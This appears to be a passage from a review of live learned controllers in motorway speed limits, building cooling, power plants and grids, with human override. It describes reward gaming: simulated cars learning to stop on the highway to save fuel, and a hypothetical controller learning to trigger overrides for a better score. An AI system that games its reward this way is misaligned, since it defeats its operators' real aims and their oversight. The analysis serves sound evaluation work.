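*MARVEL* reports in its abstract that the method improves mobility by 58.6% over the rule-based controller. That figure matches the test in which half the drivers complied. At 5% compliance, the level the researchers expected on I-24, the longest queue was only 14% shorter. That test also had two bottlenecks instead of one, so compliance may not explain the whole difference.

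Variable speed limits made the queues longer in every test. The simulator did not include the loss of capacity that can occur once a queue forms, so slowing traffic could not increase flow. The researchers suggest that fewer crashes might make up for the longer queues on a real road.

One version of the controller, trained with a different algorithm that evaluated each gantry's results separately, often showed the maximum speed limit in the middle of a queue. This resembles gaming, but it probably lowered the controller's reward, which suggests poor learning instead. At 5% compliance, this version failed to show 30 mph in congestion about 55 times per run, compared with about 20 for the version that went into service. Each failure reduced the gantry's reward by 2 points after weighting, while the mobility part of the reward added at most 0.19 points at speeds of 35 mph or below.

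### From simulated traffic to live data

The researchers had to train their model in a simulator because the gantries and sensors arrived late. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Validate Field Devices and Data Streams Before Initiating Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support* (2026) concludes that teams should wait for reliable data from the road before developing such a model, and recommends setting up simple monitoring displays early.

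Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers*, document a gap between simulated and real data. The simulated sensors averaged traffic over 60 seconds, but the live feed averages it over 90, so it reflects a sudden stop more slowly. Stop-and-go waves also occur on I-24 nearly every weekday morning, but none were deliberately created in the training traffic.

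From 1 January to 8 March 2024, the policy ran in an open-loop test. It received live sensor data and the researchers recorded its decisions, but the signs did not display them to drivers. On the morning of 8 January, it chose lower speed limits ahead of several stop-and-go waves and responded to a crash, although its training had included neither.

An open-loop test can reveal bad decisions but not how traffic would respond to them. If a policy would create a queue by lowering a speed limit too early, that queue never appears in the data. The researchers adjusted the algorithm until they were satisfied with its recorded behaviour, and new versions still go through about a month of testing on live data before they control the signs. There had been 16 software releases by December 2024.

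Accounts differ on whether the policy still learns. The Tennessee Department of Transportation's *ATCMTD Final Report for the TDOT Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support System (DSS)* (2025) describes a system that now learns from real-world data. The research papers describe a policy that was trained in simulation and then put on the road, and they mention later training on road data only as a possibility. This matters for approval because a policy that still learns may also still explore.

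### One mask and three guards

The state's traffic management centre required posted limits to stay close to the speed of the traffic. This makes the signs easy to explain to drivers, but it rules out some useful strategies, such as holding traffic well below its natural speed for a few minutes to dissolve a stop-and-go wave.

Four rules stand between the neural network and the signs.

| Rule | What it does | Example |
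|---|---|---|
| Action mask | Removes any limit more than 10 mph above the next one downstream | Behind a 40, the policy can choose only 30, 40 or 50 |
| Speed-matching guard | Replaces a choice of 30, or of 70 in dense traffic, with the traffic's speed rounded up to the next 10 | The policy chooses 30 while traffic moves at 43, and the sign shows 50 |
| Maximum-limit guard | Lowers the choice to the legal maximum for that stretch | 70 becomes 55 |
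| Debounce guard | Lowers a single sign that is higher than both its neighbours | 30, 60, 50 becomes 30, 50, 50 |

In the speed-matching example, the sign can show 50 only if the next one downstream shows at least 40. The management centre's own software then checks the limits again before posting them.

The speed-matching guard does not correct choices of 40, 50 or 60, even if the policy chooses 40 when traffic is flowing freely at 65. The researchers sensibly focused on 30 and 70 because large mismatches were most likely there with the policy they had. A retrained policy could make different mistakes, so engineers would have to check that the guard still covers the likely ones.

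### Does the policy act unaided 98% of the time?

The 2025 paper mainly reports that the policy runs "up to 98% of the time" and guards override it the rest of the time. This table shows the share of decisions that no guard changed, averaged over the first six months.

| Direction and time | All gantries | Without low-limit gantries |
|---|---|---|
| Westbound, all day | 81.3% | 98.4% |
| Westbound, peak | 78.4% | 93.0% |
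| Eastbound, all day | 87.4% | 97.6% |
| Eastbound, peak | 84.4% | 86.5% |

(The 2024 paper gives almost the same eastbound figures, 87.3% over all gantries and 86.6% for the peak without the low-limit ones.)

The headline figure excludes gantries where the maximum limit is below 70 mph. The 2024 paper counts ten such gantries, while the 2025 paper mentions six in each direction. All gantries share one policy that doesn't account for local maximums, so in light traffic it selects 70 mph and the guard lowers the limit at these gantries. These overrides are frequent but predictable, and there is a reasonable case for reporting them separately.

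Averaging over the whole day is more misleading, because at three in the morning the right limit is nearly always 70, and a program that always chose 70 would also pass the guards. The policy's decisions matter most when queues form. In the eastbound peak, the guards changed 13.5% of them, even excluding the low-limit gantries. The speed-matching guard made most of those changes.

The published override figures also count a decision as the policy's own when the mask restricted it. In simulation, the policy without a mask broke the 10 mph rule at most about twice per three-hour run on average, so the mask probably changes few decisions. The figures don't show how often it changes them on the road.

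### Warning drivers in time

A better test of the policy is whether drivers see a low limit before they reach slow traffic. Zhang and colleagues counted each case in which a car slowed below 30 mph between two gantries, and checked whether the first gantry had shown a 30 mph limit as the car passed. They classified a warning as false if the car stayed above 40 mph until the next gantry.

The researchers could measure this unusually well because 276 cameras film every vehicle on a four-mile section of the road, a research site called I-24 MOTION. They used the camera data to calculate the paths of virtual cars on 15 weekday mornings in June 2024. They also ran the old rule-based controller on the same sensor data without letting it change the signs.

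| Controller | Input data | Data used to judge it | Slowdowns with a warning | False warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | Radar | Radar | 98.0% | 8.0% |
| Learned | Radar | Cameras | 88.6% | 1.6% |
| Rule-based | Radar | Cameras | 74.4% | 1.7% |
| Learned | Cameras | Cameras | 94.0% | 0.8% |
| Learned, separate limit per lane | Cameras | Cameras | 96.1% | 1.6% |

The policy seems to miss only 2% of slowdowns when judged by the radar data it uses, but camera data show that it misses 11.4%. Short slowdowns don't show up in radar averages, so neither the policy nor anyone who judges it by the same data can detect them. An owner therefore needs an independent measurement even when nobody suspects gaming.

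Camera data showed that the learned policy still warned drivers of many more slowdowns than the rule-based controller did, with about the same share of false warnings. This is the strongest evidence that the policy itself is an improvement, because both controllers faced the same traffic and the rule-based one was the latest version. Giving the policy better input, from cameras instead of radar, cut its missed warnings by almost half.

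The policy also responded faster than the rule-based controller to unexpected queues, such as those behind a crash. The researchers marked 546 such queues by hand between January and June 2024. The policy took less than a minute on average to lower a speed limit, compared with 2.15 minutes for the controller. Staff at the management centre typically recorded an incident more than nine minutes after it began. Some of them now treat an unexpected low limit as a sign of an incident.

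### A 26% fall in crashes, or 14%?

A policy can warn drivers well without preventing crashes, and the crash results are much less clear. According to the abstract of the 2025 paper, the speed-limit system reduced the crash rate by 26%. A July 2026 listing from the U.S. Department of Transportation, *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits*, puts the reduction at 14%. Both figures come from the same comparison, between the year before the signs went live on 20 June 2023 and the year after.

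| | Year before, crashes a month | Year after, crashes a month | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs below the maximum limit | 18.4 | 15.8 | −14% |
| Signs at the maximum limit | 23.6 | 26.5 | +12% |
| Total | 42.0 | 42.3 | +1% |

The researchers ran sensor data from the year before through the algorithm to work out when the signs would have shown a lower limit.

The 26% appears to be the sum of the 14% fall and the 12% rise, but these percentages can't be added because they have different starting points. Comparing the two changes has some logic, since crashes at the maximum limit might show what would have happened without the signs. Dividing one ratio by the other gives a fall of 24%. CPS-VO's official first-anniversary notice, *AI-Driven Speed Control System Marks One Year of Safer Roads on I-24*, reports the 14% and 12% separately.

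Total crashes hardly changed while traffic grew by 6.6%, so crashes per vehicle fell by about 5%. The state also reports that crashes rose by about 19% on one nearby motorway and 9% on another, which suggests that they might have risen on I-24 too without the signs.

The 14% fall could also be chance. It corresponds to about 221 crashes in the first year and 190 in the second, and two years with the same underlying risk would differ by at least that much about one time in eight. Secondary crashes, those caused by an earlier crash, fell from 7.2 to 3.6 a month, which is harder to explain by chance.

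These counts omit many crashes, because they include only those that caused an unusual queue and appeared in the management centre's records. Over about five months, the centre recorded 56% of the crashes the cameras detected. The state says the share of incidents it records has since risen, which would make the second year look worse than it was.

### The signs or the policy?

Neither percentage isolates the effect of the learned policy, which controlled the signs for only about three and a half months of the "after" year. The rule-based controller ran them for the rest. State of Tennessee (2023) had already reported a 25% fall in crashes for June to August 2023, before the learned policy took over.

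The Tennessee Department of Transportation report uses police crash records to compare each period separately with the average for the same months in earlier years.

| Period | Controller | Crashes, earlier years | Crashes, this period | Change | Change in rear-end crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June to September 2023 | Rule-based | 448 | 369 | −18% | −17% |
| September 2023 to February 2024 | Rule-based | 827 | 822 | −1% | 0% |
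| March to December 2024 | Learned | 1,528 | 1,283 | −16% | −23% |

The learned policy did better than the two rule-based periods combined, in which crashes fell by 7%. But the change in crashes under rule-based control ranged from −18% to −1%, so something other than the type of controller has a large effect. The periods covered different seasons, and drivers had more time to get used to the signs. The state's operators also gained signs that close individual lanes, which could prevent crashes whichever controller sets the speed limits.

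The total cost of crashes rose by 14% while the learned policy was in use, even though there were fewer crashes. The state attributes the increase mainly to serious-injury crashes, which rose from 27 to 30. But at the state's own rates of $1.25 million for a serious injury and $13.2 million for a death, three more serious injuries and one fewer death would lower the cost by about $9 million. The reported increase is $32 million, so the state's explanation doesn't fit its figures.

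*Evaluating the Impacts of I-24 Smart Corridor Strategies* (Gu and Han, 2025) uses comparison roads to estimate how many crashes would have happened without the signs. Gu and Han find 14.0% fewer rear-end crashes and 3.2% fewer sideswipes than expected. This is better evidence for the signs than a before-and-after count, but they deliberately don't compare the algorithms that control them.

Their results for serious injuries are uncertain. They report a fall of 18.1%, but their table lists 34 serious-injury crashes against an expected 29.3, which would be a rise. The stated reduction would be correct if the actual number were 24, so one of the figures is probably a misprint. They count 213 secondary crashes in the two years before the signs and 174 in the two years after, a fall of 18%, which is much less than the 50% in the state's one-year comparison.

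The state did not want to switch the signs off for an experiment, because drivers might lose the benefit. It could still compare the two controllers by using each in alternate weeks, which would keep the signs on and let both run in similar weather, traffic and roadworks. At the recent crash rate, a year of alternating would be just long enough to detect a difference of about 10% in crashes. A change in deaths would take far longer to detect.

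### Slower journeys and two estimates of value

Slowing drivers earlier can lengthen their journeys. Gu and Han found that peak delay per mile rose by 41.4% westbound, towards Nashville, and by 9.8% eastbound. Congestion began 20 to 30 minutes earlier and lasted 30 to 60 minutes longer. They think the signs' cautious settings are a likely cause, but westbound traffic also grew. The average westbound peak journey took 29.7 minutes in the year before the signs, 32.5 in the first year with them and 31.4 in the second.

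Drivers obeyed the signs less in the fast lane than in the slow lane, and less on the way into Nashville than on the way out. Compliance is hard to interpret because the limits change with the traffic. If a queue moves at 20 mph under a sign showing 30, its drivers count as compliant even though the sign didn't affect their speed.

The state's evaluation estimates $4.98 in benefits for every dollar spent, while Gu and Han estimate $1.13. The state counts prevented deaths and reduced delay, spreads the benefits over 15 years and discounts them at 3.1% a year. Gu and Han leave out deaths because there were too few to analyse, count no savings in delay because delay had increased, and use a 10-year period and a 7% discount rate. Both estimates cover the signs and other equipment as well as the software, so neither gives the value of replacing the rule-based controller.

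### Signals in Greater Manchester and Cambridge

Learned signal control began running live in Greater Manchester in 2020, in the same area as the simulated comparison of rewards. It later controlled five junctions together and then ran unattended during the day with automatic alerts. At one junction in Salford, journey times fell by 23%. In Cambridge, a learned controller did about as well as a conventional system that engineers had recalibrated.

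Equally good controllers could produce both results. Suppose it takes 100 seconds to get through a junction under timings that nobody has updated for years, 80 seconds after engineers recalibrate them, and 77 seconds under a learned controller. The learned controller cuts journey times by 23% compared with the old timings but by only 4% compared with the new ones. Recalibration alone cuts them by 20%, so most of the 23% reduction doesn't require a learned controller.

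A city deciding what to buy should therefore recalibrate its existing system before the trial. Even if the two systems then performed equally well, the learned controller could be the better choice if it kept working well while the conventional timings went out of date. Testing this would require a trial lasting several years that recorded how much engineering time each system needed.

*Traffic-R1* (2025) describes a signal controller based on a language model with 3 billion parameters, trained by reinforcement learning in simulated traffic. The paper reports that the controller manages signals for more than 55,000 drivers a day and has shortened average queues by over 5%. School holidays or nearby roadworks could change queues by that much, so the result depends on which days and junctions the developers compared.

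### Cars that learned to stop on the highway

In November 2022, before the speed-limit signs went live, researchers tested learned controllers in 100 cars on I-24. The controllers were meant to smooth out stop-and-go waves. A car can do this by leaving some space in front and driving at a steadier speed, which also saves fuel for the drivers behind it.

*Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025) reports that when saving fuel dominated the reward, the cars learned in simulation to stop in the middle of the highway. A stationary car uses very little fuel per second, but it makes no progress. This is specification gaming, much like the blocked on-ramp in the merging experiments.

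The researchers limited the controller to a minimum and maximum gap to the car in front, so a controlled car could neither tailgate nor stand still while the traffic ahead drove away. They also added a penalty to the reward for fuel used by human drivers behind the controlled car, because it could otherwise save fuel by making them use more. In the road test, camera data suggested that traffic around the controlled cars used 15 to 20% less energy. The researchers estimated this from the vehicles' movements, since they could not measure fuel use in every car.

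The team found this fault during development, and there seems to be no published account of a learned controller gaming its reward in live traffic. The lack of reports is weak evidence that gaming doesn't happen, because outsiders rarely have the data to check. For I-24, Zhang and colleagues published the code along with the policy's inputs and decisions for one morning peak. These are enough to calculate the reward for that morning, but a test for gaming would need the same data over many months and complete crash records.

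## What deployments in grids, power plants and cooling show

Cooling is the best-documented use of learned control outside transport. Electricity is easy to meter, and large buildings usually warm slowly enough for a conventional controller to take over when something goes wrong. Most published systems in power plants and grid control rooms only advise staff, or run on live data without acting on it.

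### From advice to direct control in Google's data centres

In 2016, DeepMind and Google built a program that recommended cooling settings for Google's data centres, and staff carried out its advice by hand. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, report that operators learned from it, for example to spread the cooling load over more machines. But the operators complained that following the advice took too much effort, so the next version controlled the cooling directly. Every five minutes, it read thousands of sensors, predicted the effects of possible actions with neural networks, and picked the actions with the lowest predicted energy use among those that met the safety constraints.

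The operators write those constraints, and the data centre's local control system checks each action again against its own limits. The program discards any action whose effects it can't predict with confidence. If the program breaks a constraint or staff switch it off, the plant returns to its conventional rules. Google also kept the program within a narrow operating range at first, accepting smaller savings.

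Gamble and Gao report an improvement of 12% when direct control began and about 30% nine months later. They compare the plant with its own past performance and don't say whether they adjusted for the weather. That could matter, since one operator praised the program for using cold winter conditions to make colder water.

Their measure is the electricity used per ton of cooling, which can improve even as total electricity use rises. Suppose a plant's servers need 1,000 tons of cooling, and the plant uses 600 kW to deliver it, or 0.60 kW per ton. If the plant instead delivers 1,200 tons with 660 kW, the ratio falls to 0.55, but the plant uses 10% more electricity to overcool the building. Nothing suggests that this happened at Google, but an owner should also ask for total consumption.

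### When the controller's score overstated the saving

Another Google team worked on the server floor itself, where fans and water valves keep the air between the racks cool. Lazic, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, started with a program that had no model of the floor and let it change fan speeds and valve openings at random for three hours. They kept each setting within a range known to be safe from past data. They also limited the size of each change, because large jumps can wear out the hardware. From these three hours the program learned a simple linear model, which it then used to minimise

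Σ q(x − target)² + Σ r(u − lowest setting)².

Here x is a temperature or air pressure, u is a fan speed or valve opening, and q and r are weights. The second sum stands in for the cost of power and water.

In a comparison limited to periods when both systems were close to their targets, the learned controller scored 116.7 on its own quadratic cost function and the existing local controllers scored 142.2, a reduction of 18%. The actual monetary cost was 6% lower. Lazic and colleagues explain that the real cost isn't quadratic and can change over time. Both figures improved, so this isn't gaming, but using the controller's own score to report the saving would have overstated it threefold.

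A version that directly controlled the air temperature at the racks cut the monetary cost by about 9%. The learned controllers ran for only about a day each, compared with a week for the existing ones. The existing controllers were cheaper when the servers were less busy and the incoming water was cool.

The program regulated the median reading of each local group of sensors, so that a single broken sensor couldn't make it respond wrongly. But in a group of five, two sensors could show dangerous heat without changing the median. A separate alarm on the highest reading would detect this.

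### Two buildings on alternate days

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes the most careful test, which the team ran with Trane, a building controls supplier, at two commercial facilities. One was a plant that cooled several university buildings, and the other was a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

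The reward was minus the energy the chiller plant used in each five-minute step. The researchers expressed everything else the owners wanted as 59 limits on the controller's settings and 24 limits on measured quantities such as water temperature. They had considered penalties instead, but found it very hard to get people to say how large the penalty for a given violation should be.

At each step, the program generates up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfy the first 59 limits. Ten neural networks then predict each combination's energy use and the 24 measured quantities over the next 15 minutes. For each quantity, the program adds the spread between the networks to their average prediction, and it rejects the combination if any total is over its limit. For example, if the limit is 45°F (about 7°C) and the average prediction is 44.5°F, the program rejects the combination when the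 spread is 0.7°F but not when it is 0.3°F. From the remaining combinations, the program usually chooses the one with the lowest predicted energy use, after a similar allowance for uncertainty.

In 5% of decisions, the system tries another promising combination to learn from the result, and it retrains every night on the latest data. Because it explores on a live building, the measured savings already reflect any losses from exploration.

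The learned controller and Trane's rule-based one ran on alternate days for three months at each site. The researchers compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling load, which matters for savings of this size. For example, suppose both controllers use 300 kW in cool hours and 500 kW in hot ones. If one runs for 60 cool hours and 40 hot ones, and the other for the reverse, their averages are 380 and 420 kW. The first would appear to save almost 10%, even though both use the same power under the same conditions.

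The learned controller used 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the other site. Trane had retuned its own controller beforehand, so this was a harder test than Google's comparison with its own past performance. Savings were largest in cool weather and at low load, when spare capacity left more options for running the plant. Both trials ran between the warm and cool seasons, so savings might be smaller over a full summer.

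The researchers excluded the two hours after each handover so that neither controller was judged on conditions the other had left behind. This creates a loophole, because a controller that let the water warm up just before a handover would save energy on its own day, and the energy needed to cool the water again would not be counted. The effect is probably minor, since there was only one handover a day and the water temperature had limits.

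The reward also covers only the chiller plant. Warmer water takes less energy to produce, but the building's fans may then have to move more air to cool the same rooms. Luo and colleagues report that the controller sometimes raised the supply water to its maximum permitted temperature, so an owner who repeats the trial should meter the fans too. They judged comfort by whether the plant stayed within the managers' limits, so a room that was too warm while the water was within range would not have counted against the controller.

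Sources disagree on whether Google's data centres count as a use of reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) includes the two buildings but not the data centres, citing the lack of a public primary source. But Luo and colleagues, many of them from DeepMind and Google, describe the two algorithms as similar. The label matters little to an owner, since any program that searches for the best-scoring action can exploit a flaw in the score.

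### Limits that were wrong and a sensor that might be

The building managers had never had to write their requirements as inequalities. They could easily recognise a bad situation but couldn't list them all in advance. Three kinds of error appeared during deployment or preparation for it.

Some limits contradicted each other, so at certain steps no combination of settings satisfied them all. When that happened, the program produced no action and the plant went back to the rule-based controller. The engineers traced the conflict and worked with Trane to correct it.

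Other limits were too strict. The engineers regularly compared the two controllers' decisions and found that the old one had taken actions the new one was forbidden to take. Sometimes both were breaking the written limits, which suggested that the limits were wrong. Trane helped relax them. The team also found sensors that reported in different units from the constants in the limits.

Even a correct requirement could cover too long a period for the program to handle. A chiller must not switch on and off more than once in two hours, but the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead. The team set the number of chillers with hand-written rules instead of the learned model. They also gave the program no control over the order in which chillers take turns, which changes only every few weeks.

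In one successful deployment, whether the program met the intended limit depended on which sensor was accurate. The 45°F limit applied to a sensor in the shared supply pipe, and the sensors inside the chillers read 2°F higher. The program learned to request 47°F from a chiller, which brought the pipe sensor's reading to exactly 45°F. If the chiller sensor was reading high, this avoided overcooling. If the pipe sensor was reading low, the water was actually at 47°F, and the program met the written limit but broke the intended one. The log would look the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires checking the pipe sensor against a calibrated thermometer.

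The most instructive problem was that the networks failed to learn how the controller's settings affected energy use. The old controller had kept many settings constant, so the networks could predict energy use well from weather and load alone, but they were useless for choosing actions. To test for this, the engineers took a recorded situation with two chillers running, changed it to one, and checked whether the predicted energy use moved as experts expected. They used these tests to decide which model to install, even when that meant accepting a slightly higher prediction error.

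The 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* still finds that evidence from deployments lags behind the algorithms. Luo and colleagues list a few smaller live trials, including one that controlled hot-water tanks and heat pumps in 20 houses.

### Combustion advice at four coal plants

Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepThermal*, trained a policy to tune the burning of coal, using one to two years of records from each plant and a simulator learned from the same records. The reward was

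0.8 × combustion efficiency + 0.2 × reduction in nitrogen oxides,

because most plants care chiefly about efficiency. Limits on quantities such as load, pressure and temperature went into a single weighted cost, whose expected total had to stay below a threshold. One limit can therefore be broken if the others are comfortably met.

The system is in use at four plants in China, where it only recommends settings and operators make the changes. A screen shows the current and recommended value of each setting and uses colours to mark large and medium differences. Zhan and colleagues published results from six tests at two of the plants. Each test lasted between one and about two hours.

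| Plant | Load (MW) | Largest gain in efficiency (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nanning | 270 | 0.52 |
| Nanning | 290 | 0.31 |
| Nanning | 310 | 0.48 |
| Langfang | 200 | 0.65 |
| Langfang | 250 | 0.56 |
| Langfang | 300 | 0.51 |

These gains would be valuable if they lasted. The researchers estimate that a gain of half a percent at a 600 MW unit saves more than 4,000 tons of coal a year. But each figure is the highest value reached during the test minus the value at the start, and no comparison unit ran under the old settings at the same time. If efficiency fluctuated at random with a standard deviation of 0.2 points and the test included 12 independent readings, the highest would exceed the first by about 0.3 points on average even if the advice did nothing. Other measurements support a real effect. In one test at Langfang, the exhaust gas cooled from 136.7 to 128.1°C, and in another,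 the unburnt carbon in the ash fell from 0.56% to 0.38%.

Zhan and colleagues report no trouble, but an operator stood between the policy and the boiler and might have ignored bad advice. The published tests don't show how often that happened. The policy could also cause slow damage. Oxygen in the flue gas fell in the Nanning tests, which is a sign of more efficient burning, but running a boiler with too little spare air for months can corrode its walls. The reward has no term for corrosion, and a two-hour test can't reveal it.

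### Voltage control in Jiangsu and Nagano

Grid Mind, a voltage controller from a research arm of China's State Grid, began on a simulated test grid. Diao, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reported good results over tens of thousands of scenarios. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Electric Transmission Voltage Control* (2020) found that the task was easier than those results suggest, because two fixed sets of voltage settings were enough for every scenario. The good results are therefore weak evidence that the controller can respond to the grid as it is supposed to.

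In November 2019, the developers installed a newer version in the control centre of Jiangsu's power company. Diao, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation*, describe its work on the city grid of Zhangjiagang, which has 45 substations and 12 generators. Every five minutes it receives a snapshot of the grid and proposes voltage settings for the generators. The goal is to cut energy losses by at least 0.5% with every line and voltage within its limits. The reward depends on the result:

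| Result of the action | Reward |
|---|---|
| A line or voltage is outside its limits | −(line excess) ÷ 10 − (voltage excess) ÷ 100 |
| All within limits, losses lower | 50 + 1,000 × reduction |
| All within limits, losses up by less than 2% | −1 − 50 × increase |
| All within limits, losses up by 2% or more | −100 |

As printed, this reward can favour leaving a voltage out of range. The permitted range is 0.97 to 1.07. If one substation is at 1.08, the voltage excess is (1.08 − 1.07) × (1.08 − 0.97) = 0.0011, and the penalty is about 0.00001. Lowering the voltage usually raises losses, because the lines must carry more current to deliver the same power. If the correction raises losses by 1%, the reward is −1.5, so the policy scores better by leaving the voltage at 1.08.

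The results don't suggest that it learned this. Of 1,019 snapshots with a voltage violation, it fully corrected 1,014 and improved the other five. An action that fixes the voltage and also reduces losses earns more than 50, and such an action was probably available most of the time.

Over six weeks, the program produced valid settings for 99.41% of 7,249 snapshots, with losses 3.6% lower on average. The other 0.59% would mean one to two invalid decisions a day. The test was also easy, because the researchers appear to have made three copies of the data, shuffled them, and used 80% for training and 20% for testing. In that case, about 96% of the test snapshots had at least one identical copy in the training set.

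These calculations used live snapshots, so they amount to an open-loop test. A pilot in which the program would switch voltage equipment itself was still under way at the time. Also in 2020, Zhou, Wang and colleagues, who included several of the same researchers, examined problems with reward design in learned voltage control. They proposed training the network directly on effective actions instead of using reinforcement learning.

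A Japanese system has been in operation for longer, since 16 May 2023. Solar power had made voltages fluctuate more in the Nagano region. The old method relied mostly on transformers and other switched equipment to adjust them. This equipment was operating more and more often, and the added wear could raise maintenance costs. Fukuzawa, Asami and Osaki (2026), in *Utilization of Artificial Intelligence for Voltage and Reactive Power Control*, describe a replacement that also adjusts the generators. They calculated the best settings for a year of past conditions and trained a model to reproduce them, without reinforcement learning. They describe the system as assisting the operators, so staff apparently still take part in the decisions.

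### Switching and balancing in European control rooms

European operators have been more cautious with switching than the contests on simulated grids might suggest. TenneT, which runs the Dutch grid, uses a tool called GridOptions that proposes ways to regroup substations for the next day. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, who describe the tool in *GridOptions Tool*, built it to search through possible arrangements rather than use reinforcement learning. It covers a small part of the grid, with nine adjustable substations in the first version, and the operator makes the final choice.

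The tool's objectives include requirements that the rewards used in contests mostly left out. Besides line flows, with and without the loss of a grid element, it minimises how often the arrangement changes during the day, how many substations are split, and how much switching each change requires. The program tries many random sets of weights for these objectives, so nobody had to agree on one. It finds good plans for each set and shows the operator 20 to 30 plans with different strengths. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) reports that simple plans of this kind could reduce congestion by 10 to 20%.

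Using reinforcement learning to choose grid switching actions is further from use. Holzhüter describes a German project that takes this approach and is meant to lead to a tool that advises control-room operators. NESO, Britain's system operator, reviewed existing switching tools and judged them too slow for same-day decisions and poorly designed for control rooms.

The clearest European case of a program that acts alone is in Switzerland, where the grid operator, Swissgrid, must constantly buy small amounts of extra or reduced generation to keep supply equal to demand. Swissgrid (2026) describes a program that predicts how much is needed, selects the cheapest offers and activates them automatically. It went into service between January and May 2025, and operators regularly review its actions. Swissgrid doesn't call it reinforcement learning and gives no figures for savings or errors.

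Swissgrid's system began as an advisory tool that hardly anyone used. Staff doubted that it could outperform people with decades of experience, and following its advice took too much time. Swissgrid brought in interns to help operate it, and later automated it. As at Google, a complaint about workload led to more automation, which also removed the person who had been checking each action.

### How unstated requirements came to light

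| System | What the first design missed | How it came to light | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google data centres | Staff had no time to carry out the advice | Operators' feedback | Direct control within limits set by operators |
| Commercial buildings | Some limits contradicted each other | The program found no permitted action | Constraints corrected |
| Commercial buildings | Some limits were too strict | Comparison with the old controller | Constraints relaxed |
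| Nagano voltage control | Frequent switching wears equipment | Rising operation counts under the old method | New training targets that also use the generators |
| Swissgrid | Staff had no time to use the tool | Low usage | Full automation |

None of these requirements became a new term in a reward. In the buildings, they became corrections to constraints, which are easier to explain to site staff than new reward terms.

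The building trials revealed only limits that were too tight or inconsistent, probably because of how problems were detected. A limit that is too strict stops the program or increases energy use, and the engineers were watching for both. A missing limit tends to improve the energy figures and sets off no alarm, because the alarms check only the limits that somebody has written. An owner may still notice it through complaints from occupants, repair records, or counts of how often each machine starts. Nagano's operation counts are the only such evidence in the table, and they revealed a fault in a conventional method.

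### Failures that nobody publishes

Almost all these figures come from people who built, sold or paid for the system. Companies have little reason to publish a pilot that saved nothing, which raises the published average. Suppose 20 sites try a controller whose true average saving is 4%, with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. If only sites with savings above 5% publish, readers see about nine reports with an average saving of around 9%.

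Reports of gaming are probably more distorted than reports of savings. None of these sources describes a live controller that gamed its objective, but a company that noticed one would most likely add a limit and keep using the controller. In a published list of 59 constraints, a limit added after an incident looks the same as one that was there from the start. Even Luo and colleagues, who are unusually open about what went wrong, give few details of individual incidents.

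An approver can correct for some of this by asking the vendor for a list of every site where the controller has run, including those that switched it off. For each site, the list should give the hours in control, the number of times control went back to the old system, and the date and reason for every change to a limit.

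## Human override and monitoring during operation

A learned controller in operation needs a person or a simpler system that can override it. How much a person can do depends mainly on how often the controller makes decisions and how quickly a bad decision causes harm.

### How much time people have to step in

| System | Time between decisions | What a person can realistically do |
|---|---|---|
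| Traffic signal | Under 1 second to about 20 seconds | Set limits, watch the results and switch the controller off |
| Motorway speed limits | 30 seconds | The same |
| Cooling plant | 5 minutes | Question unusual settings and supervise the rest |
| Grid switching | 5 minutes in the contests, up to a day ahead in planning tools | Approve single actions, if the proposals come early enough |

The I-24 system makes 134 decisions a minute across its 67 gantries. If each decision took five seconds to check, checking them all would require 12 people on every shift. The US Department of Transportation describes the software as recommending actions to the traffic management centre, but staff there could not check each speed limit before it appears.

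In the contest simulator, grid decisions are five minutes apart, and an overloaded line disconnects after about 15 minutes, or three decisions. Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to run a power network with trust*, put the ideal warning time at 35 minutes, so that an operator can study the problem before acting. An operator with five minutes can approve an action that a tool has already simulated, but has little chance of working out a better one.

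Operational technology is the equipment that controls physical processes such as traffic and power. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, advises owners of this equipment to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop. It also suggests using safety thresholds or readings from a second sensor to bring a person in when something looks wrong. This is more practical for traffic signals, which change too quickly for a person to approve every green light.

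### Fallback, takeover and approval

With automatic fallback, fixed logic returns the junction to a conventional timing plan when, for example, sensor data stop arriving or a queue passes a limit. The switch is fast, but the plan may be years out of date. The trigger may also depend on the same detectors as the policy. If a failed detector reports an empty side street, neither the policy nor the fallback will react to the queue there. Control can also switch back and forth repeatedly if the same queue length triggers the change in both directions. An engineer can prevent this by, for example, switching to the fixed plan at 40 waiting cars and returning control to the policy only when the queue is below 10.

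A controller that is still learning may also learn to cause overrides. If its reward is minus the queue length, and the log records zero whenever the fallback is running, then every override earns the best possible reward. Engineers can freeze the policy, or keep basing the reward on the actual queue length during overrides.

Operator takeover lets a person use information the controller lacks, such as a phone call about a burst water main, but that person may not be ready to step in. Marot and colleagues describe operators who stop paying close attention to a reliable system and, when they have to intervene, don't know what the problem is or where. CISA warns that staff may also lose the manual skills they need when the AI fails. It recommends training them to check the AI's output against other evidence, including vibration, temperature and their own senses.

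An operator who must approve actions in advance can stop a bad one before it has any effect. But approval takes time, and the grid may have changed by the time the operator approves the action. It also creates work, which is why Google and Swissgrid moved from advice to automation. The operator may eventually approve everything out of habit.

### Handing control back in a bad state

Switching off a learned controller doesn't undo its effects on traffic. Suppose it has left 60 cars waiting in a side street when an operator restores the old signal plan. That plan gives the street 15 seconds of green every 90 seconds, enough for 300 cars an hour, and 250 arrive. The queue therefore shrinks by 50 cars an hour and takes 72 minutes to clear. An operator who watches for half an hour sees a long queue under the old plan and may wrongly conclude that the learned controller was better.

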